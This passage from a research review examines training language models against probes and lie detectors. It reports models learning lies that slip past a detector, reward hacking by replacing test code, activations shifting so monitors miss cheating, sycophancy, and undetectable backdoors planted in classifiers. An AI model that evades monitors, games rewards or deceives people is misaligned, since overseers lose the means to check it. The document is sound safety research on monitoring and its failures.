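In other runs, the experimenters updated the probes after every training step. They ran the current model on the same 1,500 labelled answers and continued fitting the probe to the new activations, for 2,000 steps with a single probe and 500 with a set of probes. In a third version, they built a new probe from scratch each time. Both methods made the models much less harmful. The table gives harmfulness on 40 plainly worded requests not used in training, and the AUROC of a linear probe refitted to the finished model.

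| Detector used in training | Mistral: harmfulness | Mistral: refitted AUROC | Llama: harmfulness | Llama: refitted AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 0.73 | 0.88 | 0.76 | 0.89 |
| One linear probe, frozen | 0.61 | 0.88 | 0.53 | 0.90 |
| One linear probe, updated | 0.06 | 0.87 | 0.22 | 0.90 |
| One linear probe, rebuilt each step | 0.09 | 0.88 | 0.10 | 0.90 |
| 16 non-linear probes, frozen | 0.67 | 0.85 | 0.63 | 0.87 |
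| 16 non-linear probes, updated | 0.01 | 0.85 | 0.05 | 0.87 |
| 16 non-linear probes, rebuilt each step | 0.05 | 0.84 | 0.22 | 0.86 |

Only the large gaps in harmfulness scores are meaningful. When the experimenters scored the same versions again on the same 40 requests, the score for the Llama model trained with an updated linear probe rose from 0.22 to 0.35. The gap between the models trained with frozen probes and the rest is much larger than this 0.13 change.

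Updating the detector helps because shifting harmful and harmless activations together lowers the loss only briefly, since the next update moves the boundary with them. Training then keeps pushing activations along whatever direction currently separates harmful from harmless text, and the later layers seem to respond as if the request were harmless. That would explain why the Llama model gave a recipe for fajitas when asked about a bomb.

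The updated and rebuilt probes turned by as much as 90 degrees during training, which the experimenters take as a sign that the representation itself rotated. The angle may exaggerate the change, because probes can point in different directions even when the concept has not moved, if many directions separate the examples about equally well. When Wehner and Fritz fitted several toxicity probes to a single model, using different samples of the same data, the probes pointed in quite different directions.

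Honesty also improved on 100 prompts from MASK, a benchmark in which a model first answers a plain question about what it believes and is then pressured to say the opposite. The share of answers consistent with the model's stated belief rose from 0.47 to 0.63 with a single linear probe, 0.70 with 16 non-linear probes and 0.75 with a set of linear probes. When asked to write an article proving that *Tyrannosaurus rex* never existed, the original Qwen model invented whistleblowers and a declassified memo, while a trained version insisted that the animal was real.

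These gains are somewhat inflated because the experimenters picked the best saved version of each model by its score on the same 100 prompts, but that can hardly explain all of a rise from 0.47 to 0.75. The reported honesty runs all used updated probes, so they don't show whether frozen probes would have failed here too.

### What the models wrote instead of harmful answers

The harmfulness training made the models less dangerous without teaching them to refuse. In the versions selected from the runs with updated probes, explicit refusals made up at most 1% of answers to harmful prompts. In some answers, the model steered towards something safe. Others, such as a mining script with no working code, looked like compliance but contained nothing usable.

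A large share of the answers, especially Mistral's, were incoherent. One model, when asked for a strategy for posting fake reviews on Amazon, introduced the strategy and then counted from 1 to 61. StrongREJECT gives low scores to both gibberish and sensible refusals, so harmfulness scores fell partly because the models failed to write coherently about dangerous subjects. Zou and colleagues' circuit breakers disrupt harmful answers in a similar way.

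This breakdown is less surprising given that the loss specifies only which side of a boundary the activations should be on and contains no example of a good answer. The honesty training used the same kind of loss, but Qwen's answers stayed coherent and on topic, perhaps because the model could already write an honest answer to a pressured question.

The training reduced performance on ordinary tasks only slightly. The experimenters selected only versions that kept at least 95% of the original model's average score on tests of knowledge, mathematics and instruction-following. Instruction-following declined the most. With an updated linear probe, Llama's score fell from 0.58 to 0.51 and Mistral's from 0.45 to 0.39. The models refused no more than 6% of harmless requests that sounded dangerous.

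The safety gains also did not survive further training, although they held up under two standard jailbreak attacks that nobody had adapted to this defence. After fine-tuning on 400 ordinary, harmless conversations, the Llama model that had trained against 16 updated probes rose in harmfulness from 0.09 to 0.83. The same fine-tuning barely changed the harmfulness of the original Llama 3 8B Instruct, which has conventional safety training (0.11 before, 0.12 after). One explanation, which the experimenters have not tested, is that the probe training added only a small correction to a model without refusals, and that further training easily overrode it.

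### Whether a new probe still finds the concept

When a probe is updated during training, its score is poor evidence that the model has lost a concept, because the model has trained against that probe. Elazar and Goldberg (2018), in *Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes from Text Data*, showed this with a small network. They trained it to predict the sentiment of tweets while hiding from a classifier, trained alongside it, whether the author wrote in African-American or standard American English. At the end of training, that classifier was right 49.0% of the time, close to the 50% expected from guessing. A fresh classifier of the same design, trained on the finished network's activations for the same tweets, was right 56.0% of the time, and 59.7% on new tweets.

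*Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* therefore relies on refitted probes. In the models trained with updated probes, refitted linear probes scored close to those on the original models. Their AUROC was 0.85 to 0.90 for harmfulness, compared with 0.88 to 0.89 originally, and 0.98 to 0.99 for dishonesty, compared with 0.99. Wehner and Fritz had found similar results for toxicity after including frozen probes in the loss, with refitted AUROCs of 0.957 to 0.973.

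In the table, the refitted AUROC hardly depends on whether the probe was frozen or updated during training. It is 0.90 for both Llama models trained against a single probe, one frozen and one updated, though one model still gives harmful answers and the other mostly doesn't. So refitting a probe can restore monitoring after a frozen one has failed, but a high AUROC doesn't show whether the model's behaviour improved. The AUROCs are slightly lower for models trained against 16 probes, but this happens with frozen probes too, so updating probably didn't cause it. With 250 test examples in each class, chance alone can change these AUROCs by about 0.015.

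The choice of test texts matters more than these small differences. The refitted probes scored fixed answers from the dataset that supplied their training examples, and the finished model processed these answers rather than generating them. A high AUROC therefore shows that the model still represents harmful and harmless text differently when someone else wrote it. A monitor, however, has to detect harmful text that the model itself is writing, and the loss acted on the activations produced during that writing.

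The experimenters also tested answers that the original models had written to the fine-tuning prompts. On these, the AUROC for harmfulness was 0.91 to 1.00 after training, with the largest fall from 0.97 to 0.91. On an independent dataset it was 0.93 to 0.99. Honesty improved on the MASK benchmark, but linear probes could barely have served as a monitor there even before training. Their AUROC for dishonesty was 0.73 in the original Qwen model and 0.69 to 0.72 after training.

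A refitted probe may also detect something that the model doesn't use. In *Pretty Linear Liars*, Emneby, Yocum and Allen (2026) proved that ordinary least squares, a common way to fit linear probes, amplifies directions in which activations vary little but happen to correlate with the label. Penalising large probe weights helped up to a point. In a toy model and Llama-2-7B, changing activations along the resulting directions affected the model's output more as expected. When a trained Llama model answered a harmful request with a dessert recipe, a refitted probe gave its highest scores to the word "bomb". The experimenters read this as evidence that the model still represents the harmful concept, but the probe could equally be responding to alarming words.

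### Nanda's predictions and longer training

Many people in AI safety call training against interpretability tools "the most forbidden technique". *goodfire and training on interpretability*, a post on the forum LessWrong, summarises the worry as a rule that optimization pressure on an interpretability technique eventually degrades it. Developers would then lose the independent check they had hoped to run on the finished model.

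Nanda thinks the question is open and worth studying, but he was most worried about refitting the probe regularly, for instance every 100 steps. He expected this to produce models whose representations are hard to probe, but thought that after training against a frozen probe, a developer could probably just fit another. Unfortunately, in his view, regular refitting would probably also make the training more effective.

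The September study supports him on two of these points. After training against frozen probes, refitted probes still worked, and training against updated probes changed behaviour far more. His main worry did not happen in these runs, even though the experimenters updated the probes after every step rather than every hundred steps. One possible sign of it was that harmfulness became harder to detect in some of the later layers when they rebuilt the probe from scratch each time. The AUROCs in the table come from whichever layer gave the best result, so they would not reveal a loss confined to a few layers.

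A commenter on Nanda's post had argued that if a model has already shifted its representation in a way that a new linear probe can follow, the next shift will probably be of the same kind, so refitting is no less likely to work than before. Nanda replied that repeated refitting puts much more pressure on the representation's probeability and will *eventually* destroy it. The study is evidence for the commenter's view over a short run, but it can't refute Nanda's claim about the long run.

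Training was very short, with 50 steps (800 answers) for harmfulness and 30 steps (480 answers) for honesty. The experimenters trained only LoRA adapters, which are small sets of extra weights added to the model, and the KL penalty kept the adapted model close to the original. They leave open what stronger optimization would do.

The design also applied less of the pressure Nanda had in mind than the number of updates suggests. The probes were trained on fixed answers from a dataset, but the loss was applied to answers the model wrote. The model could therefore lower the loss by writing answers that resembled the harmless examples, and the loss did not directly reward making the harmful examples harder to recognise.

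Elazar and Goldberg's network had that incentive, since it and its classifier trained on the same tweets. It also trained for much longer, with 50 passes over 166,000 tweets. A fresh classifier could detect the author's dialect with 64.5% accuracy without the adversarial training and 56.0% with it, so the training removed more than half of the classifier's advantage over guessing. A small network trained from scratch is a loose guide to a large language model, but the result suggests that Nanda's worry would become more realistic if developers trained for longer and fitted the probes to the same texts that the loss acts on.

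A developer could also use gradients to keep a concept easy to probe. Dingeto added small linear classifiers to a model during training and rewarded the model for making certain content readable to them. On Pythia-160M, a small language model, this raised the AUROC of independently fitted probes for 64 chosen words from 0.77–0.80 to 0.97–0.99 and barely affected the model's ability to predict text. The presence of a word is a much simpler concept than the harmfulness of a request. The method also needs the same caution as the others. When Dingeto first tried it with 512 words, the added classifiers reached a low loss by always answering "absent", and a newly fitted probe could not detect the words.

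## Training that uses detector scores as rewards or labels

A developer can train against a detector without passing gradients through it. The detector scores finished answers, and the scores determine which answers training makes more likely. The training algorithm gets one number per answer and no information about which change in the activations would have lowered it. The model can still learn to evade the detector, but only by trial and error.

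### How a score reaches the weights

In reinforcement learning, the model in training (the policy) writes answers and receives a reward for each. To raise the average reward, training moves the weights θ along

E[ R(y) · ∇ log π(y) ]

where y is an answer, R(y) is its reward, π(y) is the probability that the policy writes it, and E is the average over the policy's answers. The factor ∇ log π(y) is the direction in which the weights must move to make y more likely. The reward only sets how far they move, and whether forwards or backwards.

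Most of the studies below use a version called GRPO (group relative policy optimization). The policy generates several answers to the same prompt, and GRPO adjusts each answer's reward by subtracting the group's average reward and dividing by the group's standard deviation. If four answers receive rewards of 2, 1, 1 and −1, the average is 0.75 and the adjusted rewards are about 1.15, 0.23, 0.23 and −1.61. Training then makes the first answer much more likely, the next two slightly more likely and the last one much less likely.

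DPO (direct preference optimization) works from a fixed list of answer pairs instead. With y⁺ for the preferred answer and y⁻ for the rejected one, it minimises

−log σ( β · [ log π(y⁺)/π₀(y⁺) − log π(y⁻)/π₀(y⁻) ] )

where π₀ is the model before this training, σ is the logistic function and β controls how closely the policy stays to π₀. The detector's score does not appear in the formula. It matters only beforehand, in deciding which answer of each pair gets the plus sign.

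### Whose activations the detector reads

A detector used in training can read either the policy's own activations or those of a frozen copy of the original model as it processes the policy's text. With a frozen copy, the reward depends only on the text, so the policy can lower its detector score only by writing something different, not by changing its activations alone.

If the detector reads the policy's own activations, the reward also depends directly on the weights, and the exact gradient of the average reward has a second term:

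E[ R · ∇ log π(y) ] + E[ ∂R/∂θ ]

The second term is the gradient that passes through the probe and directly changes the activations. Reinforcement learning omits this term because it treats the reward as a constant when computing gradients. But the same text can earn a higher reward if the activations change, so training can still favour such a change if it happens by chance.

A study with a frozen reader tests only evasion through text, so it cannot show whether a model would learn to hide its representations. Evasion through text resembles an attacker's search for a prompt that a fixed detector misses, except that training stores the result in the weights, so ordinary users get evasive answers without looking for them.

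In *Breaking the Solver Bottleneck*, Wolf, Watts and colleagues (2026) give an example of fitting text to a fixed probe. They trained a model to write practice problems that another model, the solver, would get right in one to three of eight attempts. Running the solver on every candidate would have been slow, so they used a probe on a frozen copy of the problem-writing model to predict which problems would meet this target, and used its prediction as the reward.

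Wolf and colleagues trained a policy to write problems for a small coding solver, using a probe's score as the reward. The share of good problems rose from 10.1% to 20.0%. They measured this by running the solver, so the policy had not merely fooled the probe. But its problems converged on a narrow topic. Rewarding each problem with the lowest score from several probes reduced this, and good problems were still 86% more common than before training. They also point out that a probe can classify test examples accurately and still be useless as a reward if it gives nearly the same score to everything the policy writes.

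A frozen reader also has a safety drawback. Its activations reflect how the original model processes a text, not what the policy computed while writing it. If the policy states a falsehood that the original model would have believed, the frozen reader's activations may contain no sign of a lie. Using a frozen reader therefore loses part of the advantage of reading activations instead of text.

### A lie detector that labels the training data

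*Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion* (Cundy and Gleave, 2025) studies a way for a company to save money on human labels. Cheap labellers prefer a lie to the truth if they don't notice the lie, while expensive labellers always notice. The company trains a lie detector on a few expensively labelled examples and sends only the answers the detector flags to the expensive labellers.

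They simulated this with a dataset of 65,000 examples, each with background facts, a question, a truthful answer and a deceptive one. In one example, an app has recommended unsuitable content to children and the chief financial officer asks whether anything unusual has happened. The truthful answer describes the incident and the deceptive one denies it. An answer counted as deceptive only if the background facts directly contradicted it.

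The detector was a linear probe on the middle layer of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, fitted to 5% of the data. An undetected lie was worth 2, the truth 1 and a detected lie −1. The simulated labeller preferred the lie with probability

exp(R_lie) / ( exp(R_lie) + exp(R_truth) )

which is 73% for an undetected lie. For a detected lie the formula gives 12%, although the paper puts it at about 5%.

Cundy and Gleave then trained policies on these labels using DPO or GRPO. DPO used the labelled pairs directly. For GRPO, they first trained a reward model to predict the labels, then used it to score answers that the policy wrote. They used the detector only for labelling, when they applied it to the original Llama's activations on answers written by other models. A policy could therefore evade the detector only through its choice of words.

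How often the trained policy deceived depended on the training method and on the detection rate, the share of lies that the detector caught. With GRPO, more than 85% of the policy's answers were deceptive when the detection rate was below roughly 70%, but policies were mostly honest when it was above 90%. DPO kept deception under 25% at realistic detection rates. The original Llama model gave deceptive answers 22% of the time, mostly where the background included a takeover of the assistant by outsiders or where the lie was trivial. GPT-4o classified the answers as deceptive or not, and its labels matched human labels in 91% of cases.

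Simple arithmetic suggests that the GRPO policies had learned which lies get through. If a policy could not tell which of its lies the detector would miss, then at detection rate t a lie would earn on average

2(1 − t) − t = 2 − 3t

The expected reward for lying exceeds the truth's reward of 1 only if the detection rate t is below one third. The policies kept lying when t was two thirds. Cundy and Gleave confirmed that the policies' lies nearly always escaped the detector used in training.

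The same detector could produce either outcome, depending on the threshold. It had an AUROC of 0.993, and it caught about 68% of lies at a false positive rate of 0.1% and about 91% at 1%. Both thresholds would look strict to someone worried about false alarms, but the 0.1% threshold falls in the range where GRPO produced policies that lied. A developer who knew only the AUROC could not have predicted which policy would result.

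One policy, trained with a detector that caught 57% of lies, lied in 93% of its answers. Nearly all its answers scored below the detector's threshold, but many scored well above truthful answers to the same prompts. Lowering the threshold after training would have caught these answers but also caused more false alarms.

### Why exploration matters

GRPO is an on-policy method, so the policy learns from answers it has just generated. In this experiment it generated eight answers to each prompt and received a score for each. If one wording of a lie scored better than another, the next update made that wording more likely, and the policy could then sample variations on it.

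DPO is off-policy, meaning that it trains the model on answers the model did not write itself. Each prompt has one truthful and one deceptive answer, so the training data doesn't show how a slightly different lie would have scored. A single pair also makes it hard to tell which features of the wording caused the detector to miss the lie. As the detection rate fell, deception under DPO rose gradually, roughly in line with the share of pairs in which the lie was labelled as the preferred answer. The model seems to have learned the labeller's average preference for lies, but not how to evade the detector.

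The KL penalty towards a reference model also limits exploration. Cundy and Gleave varied its strength using a detector that caught about 68% of lies. With a coefficient below 0.05, around 90% of answers were undetected lies, and deception fell towards zero as the coefficient rose. At the lowest coefficient, the answers degenerated into a single stock template. The penalty mattered much less with a detector that caught 91% of lies, and it made no significant difference with DPO.

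This protection depends on the reference model being honest, as this one mostly was. Cundy and Gleave point out that developers of reasoning models have been using increasingly weak KL penalties, so the protection may also be hard to keep in practice.

A less reassuring explanation for the good results at high detection rates is that the reward model had few examples from which to learn what undetected lies looked like. These lies were rare in the training data, but they still received a higher reward than the truth, so the best possible policy was still deceptive. In a variant where the reward model trained on the exact rewards, it recognised about 55% of undetected lies when the detector caught 70% of all lies, but only 35% when the detector caught 88%. With this reward model, the detector had to catch a larger share of lies before policies became honest.

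A more capable reward model, or more data, might therefore raise the detection rate that a developer needs. Rewarding the policy directly with the detector's score could also raise it, since the policy would get exact feedback about which lies go undetected. But detectors improve with model size, with AUROC rising from 0.981 on a model with one billion parameters to 0.995 on one with 70 billion. Training runs on models with one, three and eight billion parameters showed no clear trend in deception with size, though models of every size became mostly honest at detection rates above 90%.

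False alarms can also do harm. Cundy and Gleave tested a scheme that gave every flagged answer a reward of −1 without having an expensive labeller check it. Results were similar to those with the labeller up to a detection rate of about 90%. Above that, deception increased again, and one policy trained with a 95% detection rate was far more deceptive than the others. The penalised truthful answers may have given the reward model more information about what triggers the detector. These runs were preliminary, but they suggest that lowering the detector's threshold doesn't always make training safer.

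### Preference pairs chosen by a probe

Wehner and Fritz also used DPO, but to test whether probes still work after training. They used Gemma-3-1B, a small model without safety training, and prompted it with toxic comments from an online forum. Before training, the model generated candidate replies and they used a probe to select preference pairs from them, so the scores again came from the original model's activations. For comparison, they built another set of pairs with a toxicity classifier that reads only text.

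They also fine-tuned the model on toxic comments, with and without a frozen probe's toxicity estimate in the loss. This supervised fine-tuning passes gradients through the probe, so the two routes can be compared on one model. Toxicity was 22% to 23% before training.

| Training | Toxic replies | AUROC, probes used in training | AUROC, held-out probes | AUROC, refitted probes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
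| DPO, pairs from text classifier | 11% | – | 0.866 | 0.770 |
| DPO, pairs from one probe | 14% | 0.977 | 0.938 | 0.926 |
| DPO, pairs from ten probes | 15% | 0.987 | 0.994 | 0.992 |
| Fine-tuning, no probe in the loss | 38% | 0.974 | 0.957 | 0.958 |
| Fine-tuning, one probe in the loss | 35% | 0.942 | 0.947 | 0.973 |
| Fine-tuning, ten probes in the loss | 35% | 0.958 | 0.943 | 0.957 |

DPO on preference pairs chosen by a probe reduced toxicity almost as much as DPO on pairs chosen by the text classifier, and it left toxicity much easier to detect from the activations than the classifier-based training did. Including the probe in the fine-tuning loss barely reduced toxicity, and the probes used in training became slightly less accurate. Wehner and Fritz attribute most of this drop in accuracy to a general fall in the probes' scores, which a new threshold would largely correct.

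Their explanation for the DPO result is that training on preference pairs chosen by a probe encourages the model to keep the features the probe detects. This is plausible but unproven. In DPO, the policy never receives a probe score, and the loss treats pairs from a probe the same as pairs from a text classifier, so any difference must come from which pairs the probe selected. Pairs that differ strongly along the probe's direction may well strengthen that direction.

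The figures are also too noisy to support a detailed theory. Each row comes from one training run. Toxicity was measured on 100 prompts, so a rate of 11% means 11 toxic replies. If the AUROCs came from a sample of that size, the value of 0.770 would have a standard error of nearly 0.09, and the difference between it and 0.926 could be due to chance.

The low figure for the refitted probes in the text-classifier row is also suspicious because they did worse than held-out probes fitted to the model before training, when a probe fitted to the finished model should normally do better. A model that rarely writes toxic replies provides few positive examples for fitting a new probe, which could explain the low figure even if the model's representation of toxicity hasn't changed.

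The table shows that choosing preference pairs with a probe doesn't necessarily ruin the probe. A policy could still learn to evade a probe under training that allowed more exploration and used the probe to score the policy's new answers. DPO on a fixed list of pairs allows little exploration, and the probe never scored new answers here.

### Rewards from a frozen copy

Goodfire's feature rewards (Prasad et al., February 2026) combine a frozen reader with on-policy training to reduce hallucinations, meaning false claims stated as fact, in Gemma-3-12B-IT. One probe finds factual claims in an answer, and another estimates whether each claim is false. When the second probe flags a claim, the policy writes a short intervention that keeps, retracts or corrects it.

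Two further probes then score the intervention, one for retractions and one for corrections. The reward is their score multiplied by legibility and relevance ratings from the original model, which acts as a judge. These ratings make it harder to get a reward by writing strange text that happens to score well on the probes.

The main reported result was a 58% reduction in hallucinations, but most of it depended on running probes and interventions alongside the model. Without the probes, the trained policy produced 10% fewer hallucinations than the original model. Inserting the interventions into the answer as the model wrote it made later claims more accurate, which added another 35 percentage points. The remaining 13 points came from the repaired claims themselves. Reaching 58% also required sampling 32 interventions per flagged claim and using the reward probes to select the best.

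Even the 35 points come in large part from the format. Prasad and colleagues still measured a 24.9% reduction from this effect when the untrained model wrote the inserted interventions. The 10% and the rising quality of the interventions are therefore the clearest evidence about training against a probe.

That evidence suggests real improvement. Gemini 2.5 Pro, with web search, judged the claims and interventions, and the share of successful interventions rose over 360 training steps. The trained policy's answers contained 63.4 factual claims on average, against 63.6 before training, so the improvement did not come from making fewer claims. In blind comparisons on 1,000 prompts, Gemini preferred the trained policy's answer 50.9% of the time, so overall quality hardly changed. However, Gemini had also labelled the examples used to fit the probes, so any consistent mistake by Gemini could affect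 both the reward and the evaluation.

Because the reward probes ran on a frozen copy of the model, training could never reward the policy for changing its representations. The experiment therefore can't establish Goodfire's conclusion that changing behaviour was far easier for the model than changing its representations. Prasad and colleagues did check whether the reward probes still worked on the policy's own activations. Using those activations to choose among 32 interventions gave about the same success rate as using the original model's. This result is useful to a company that wants to run only one model, but it comes from a single training run and shows only that the representations did not drift far when nothing rewarded drift.

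Parekh and Goyal (2026), in *Drop the Act*, describe ProFIL, another method with a frozen reader. It targets "reasoning theater", in which a reasoning model keeps writing steps after it could already give the right answer. To label examples, they cut off a chain of reasoning after each step and told the model to answer at once. If the first correct answer appears after step c of T steps, the share of theatrical steps is

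(T − c) / (T − 1)

A ten-step chain whose answer is available after step 4 is labeled 6/9, or about 0.67. A probe was fitted to these labels and then frozen. During GRPO, a frozen copy of the original model processed each answer, and any answer whose average probe score was too high received no reward and was excluded from the update.

Parekh and Goyal report reductions in theater of 11% to 100% across four kinds of task, but the percentages make some small changes look large. The number of flagged chains fell from three in 500 to none on grade-school maths, which is the 100% reduction, and from eight to four on a test of general knowledge. On tool use, the confidence intervals overlap. The effect is large only on the programming problems, where the share of flagged chains fell from 26.7% to 7.6% of 131 chains. A simple length penalty shortened the answers to those problems but raised the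 share to 37.4%.

The probe that produced these rates was also used in training, so the policy could have learned padding that the probe doesn't recognise. To check this, Parekh and Goyal asked GPT-4.1 to assess 100 programming answers from each model without seeing the probe's scores. It rated 49% of the ordinary model's answers and 73% of the ProFIL model's as free of theater. A separate judge compared answers in pairs and found the ordinary model's answer more padded in 71% of maths pairs, 72% of tool-use pairs and 57% of programming pairs. Both judges' results support a real change in the writing, but the pairwise difference was smallest on programming, where the probe's rate had fallen by the most percentage points.

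A further audit tested whether the frozen probe could still tell theatrical answers from direct ones after training. Its AUROC on newly labelled programming answers was 1.000 before, during and after training. The probe had reached only 0.928 on held-out programming examples, so the audit probably used easier cases. If the frozen copy of the model supplied the activations, as it did in training, the audit also could not detect a shift in the policy's own activations.

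A new probe fitted to the trained policy partly fills that gap. It measured theater at 29.0% for the ordinary model and 6.9% for the ProFIL model, close to the frozen probe's figures. Each condition had only one training run, and the effect on accuracy is unclear. The ProFIL model reached a higher peak on programming problems during training (37% against 30%), but its final version solved 18.3% of the test problems, compared with 21.4% for the ordinary model.

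### Rewards from the policy's own activations

Using a frozen copy means running a second model on every answer. In ProFIL, scoring a programming answer took about 319 milliseconds, compared with 533 milliseconds for the policy's own update. A developer can avoid most of this extra time by reading the activations that the policy has already computed, but training could then teach the policy to obfuscate those activations.

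Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026), in *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, trained Qwen3-4B on programming problems in which the model could replace the real tests with its own. Without a monitor, the model learned to reward hack in all ten training runs, meaning it earned a high reward by exploiting this flaw in the task instead of doing it. They then added a penalty, as large as the reward for a correct solution, whenever a probe on the model's own activations fired.

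In most runs, the policy still learned to cheat. To find out how, Wong and colleagues ran the probe twice on the same text, once with the policy's activations and once with the original model's. If both scores are low, the text itself evades the probe, but if only the policy's score is low, the policy's representation has changed.

In every run with the penalty, the policy first evaded the probe through its text, by finding cheating answers that the probe already missed. Its activations shifted in a way that lowered the probe's scores only after cheating had become common. By the end, the probe scored the policy's activations 0.24 lower on average than the original model's on the same text, on a scale from 0 to 1. Evaluating only the finished model would not have revealed this order.

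This result shows that a reward alone can shift representations, since no gradient passed through the probe. The mechanism is less clear, but one plausible explanation is that the same weights produce both the text and the activations. When an answer is rewarded because the probe gave it a low score, an update that makes the answer more likely may also strengthen the internal state in which the model wrote it.

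The shift can occur even when behaviour improves. Wong and colleagues fitted another probe to examples of cheating from three unmonitored runs. It suppressed cheating when they repeated those runs and in seven new runs with the training problems in a different order. The repeated runs showed no shift in activations, but in the new runs the policy's activations scored 0.32 lower than the original model's, even though cheating had not spread. A developer would have seen a well-behaved model and might not have noticed that the probe had become less reliable as a monitor.

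### Stronger and weaker signals

The form of the penalty matters as well as its source. Wong and colleagues compared penalties with "screening", which removes an answer from the update if the probe flags it. With screening, the activations did not shift. The policy still learned to cheat in some runs, but only through text that the probe missed.

Screening excludes flagged answers from training, so it gives the policy less information about the probe than a penalty, which pushes the policy away from every flagged answer. ProFIL's filter falls between the two, because its flagged answers still count as zeros in the group average and so raise the adjusted reward of the others.

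As the monitor's share of the total reward increased across the experiments, runs ended in cheating less often, but the activations tended to shift more. When penalties were small or rare, the policy learned to cheat without needing to evade the monitor. With a penalty proportional to the probe's score and weighted twice as heavily as a correct solution, 40% of runs collapsed into writing only wrong answers that kept the score low.

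A comparison with artificial monitors suggests that a detector is more useful in training when the policy cannot learn to evade it. Wong and colleagues made monitors with 90% or 70% accuracy by randomly flipping some of the true labels, so the monitors' mistakes followed no pattern. These monitors did at least as well as the real probe and a language-model judge of similar or higher accuracy. Against the 90% monitor, cheating earned an average reward of about 0.8 and an honest attempt about 1.25, and the policy could not improve its odds of cheating undetected. The deceptive policies in Cundy and Gleave's experiment could improve their odds, which is why lying continued even when the detection rate was far above the break-even rate of one third.

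A high false positive rate is more acceptable in training than in deployment, since screening out a harmless answer wastes computation but doesn't bother a user. In a medical chat task, the policy could earn partial credit by agreeing with a patient's wrong guess. A simple penalty from a probe didn't help. Using the probe to screen out answers at a lower threshold, together with easier training questions, reduced sycophancy to the level of a model trained without this loophole. At that threshold, the probe flagged 75% of sycophantic answers and 48% of the others in a test set, a false positive rate far too high for monitoring live traffic.

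The same approach had little effect on a task where the model wrote short biographies and earned extra reward for detail. The probe caught 68% of fabrications in its own data but only about 30% of those that emerged during training. All these results come from one small model that answered without visible reasoning, so the balance between evading through text and shifting representations could differ in larger models.

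### Monitoring a training run without rewarding the model

A developer can also use detector scores to monitor for reward hacking during training without including them in the reward. Goodfire's *Models know when they’re reward hacking* (September 2026) found reward hacking in 50% to 96% of attempts by three leading open models on three AI agent benchmarks. Its probes detected cases that a language model reading the agents' written reasoning had missed.

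The post presents these probes as monitors and suggests using them to pause a run when a model starts to cheat, or to find faulty tasks and fix them before training continues. Goodfire described preventing models from learning to cheat as ongoing research, so the detection results do not show how reliable the probes remain when used as a training signal. The penalty for cheating on maths puzzles that the company announced in November was a separate, later application.

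Pausing a run or repairing a task puts less pressure on the probe than a penalty does, because the probe's score isn't part of the policy's reward. But if the developer repairs only the tasks on which the probe fires, the policy keeps earning rewards from cheating that the probe misses, so there is still some selection for undetected cheating.

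## Why a result on one kind does not settle the other

A company cannot infer from a probe's success against determined attackers that it will survive the next round of training, or from its survival of training that attackers will struggle to defeat it. A few lines of arithmetic show why.

### The two claims

Write θ₀ for a model's weights before a round of training and θ₁ for its weights afterwards. Let A be the set of inputs that the system accepts, and O the ordinary ones among them, which users send without trying to get past anything. For weights θ and an input x, B(θ, x) is 1 if the model shows the unwanted behaviour and 0 if it doesn't, s(θ, x) is the detector's score, and T is the alarm threshold. The two claims are then:

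Input claim: for every x in A with B(θ₀, x) = 1, s(θ₀, x) > T

Training claim: for every x in O with B(θ₁, x) = 1, s(θ₁, x) > T

The input claim covers more inputs than the training claim, but the two claims concern different weights. If the weights were the same, the input claim would imply the training claim, because it covers every ordinary input. For example, showing that no input evades the detector on the finished model would also show that no ordinary user's input evades it on that model.

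In practice this shortcut is rarely available. Testers attack one version of a model, and the developer then trains it further or replaces it. Testers also can't check every input, so they can report only that their search found nothing. If they concentrated on elaborately disguised requests, they may never have tried the plain request that a retrained model now answers without triggering an alarm.

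### A probe that reads one number

Suppose a probe reads a single activation h. Each input has harmful content s, which is 1 or 0, and a style n, which an attacker can set anywhere between −1 and 1. In ordinary text, n stays within 0.2 of zero. The activation is

h = s − cn + b

where c and b are weights, and the probe raises an alarm when h is above 0.5. The model's answer depends on s alone, because the later layers also receive s by another route. The table gives the range of h for three settings of the weights.

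| Weights | Harmful text, ordinary style | Harmful text, any style | Harmless text, any style |
|---|---|---|---|
| c = 0.3, b = 0 | 0.94 to 1.06 | 0.7 to 1.3 | −0.3 to 0.3 |
| c = 0.3, b = −1 | −0.06 to 0.06 | −0.3 to 0.3 | −1.3 to −0.7 |
| c = 0.8, b = 0 | 0.84 to 1.16 | 0.2 to 1.8 | −0.8 to 0.8 |

With c = 0.3 and b = 0, the input claim is true. The attacker's best choice is n = 1, which lowers the score of a harmful text to 0.7, still well above the threshold. Suppose the developer then trains the model with a penalty on high probe scores. The penalty pushes b down, because lowering b reduces every score without changing any of the model's answers. Once b reaches −1, the probe flags no input, not even the plainest harmful request, so the training claim is false even though the input claim was true before training.

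Every harmful text still scores above every harmless one, so refitting the threshold to −0.5 is enough to separate them perfectly again. A similar shift in all the scores also defeated the frozen probes in *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability*.

With c = 0.8 and b = 0, the probe makes no mistakes on ordinary text. If a round of training starts from these weights and does not change c or b, the training claim is true. But an attacker can still evade the probe by setting n to 0.625 or more. For example, n = 1 lowers a harmful text's score to 0.2.

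A new threshold works less well here. A threshold of 0.18 would catch every harmful text without flagging harmless text in an ordinary style, which scores at most 0.16. But it would also flag harmless text in an unusual style, with n below −0.225. If c were above 5/6, no threshold could catch every harmful text without also flagging some harmless text in an ordinary style.

Testing on ordinary text would hardly reveal the problem, because the scores for c = 0.3 and c = 0.8 never differ by more than 0.1 on such text. An attacker can exploit c for the same reason. Attacking the model at b = 0 gives equally little information about where training will move b.

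### What a dishonest trainer can hide

The toy model's weights are easy to read, but in a real network an input claim can be false without anyone being able to show it. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) studies a client who pays a provider to train a classifier, such as a bank that buys one for loan applications. The provider secretly keeps a key that lets it reverse the decision on any application by changing the application slightly.

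A hidden mechanism of this sort is called a backdoor. Goldwasser and colleagues proved that, for certain networks with one hidden layer, no efficient program can tell whether a backdoor is present, even with access to all the weights and the training data. The provider can plant the backdoor while running the exact training algorithm the client requested on the client's own data, by tampering only with the random numbers the algorithm uses. Like modern encryption, the proof relies on the assumption that some well-studied mathematical problems have no fast solution.

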